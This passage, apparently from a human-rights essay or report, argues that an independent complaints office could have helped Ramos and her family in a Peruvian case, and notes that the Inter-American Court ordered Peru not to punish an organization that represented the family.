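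An independent complaints office with the power to order the nurses to stop visiting could have helped Ramos, if she had known about it. After her death, it could have secured her medical record before health officials took it, and continued the investigation after her husband settled. People who help victims complain also need protection. In April 2025, while the Ramos case was still pending, Peru changed its law on groups that receive foreign aid, which exposed one of the organizations representing her family to sanctions. The Inter-American Court called this a threat of reprisal and ordered Peru not to punish the group for its work on the case.
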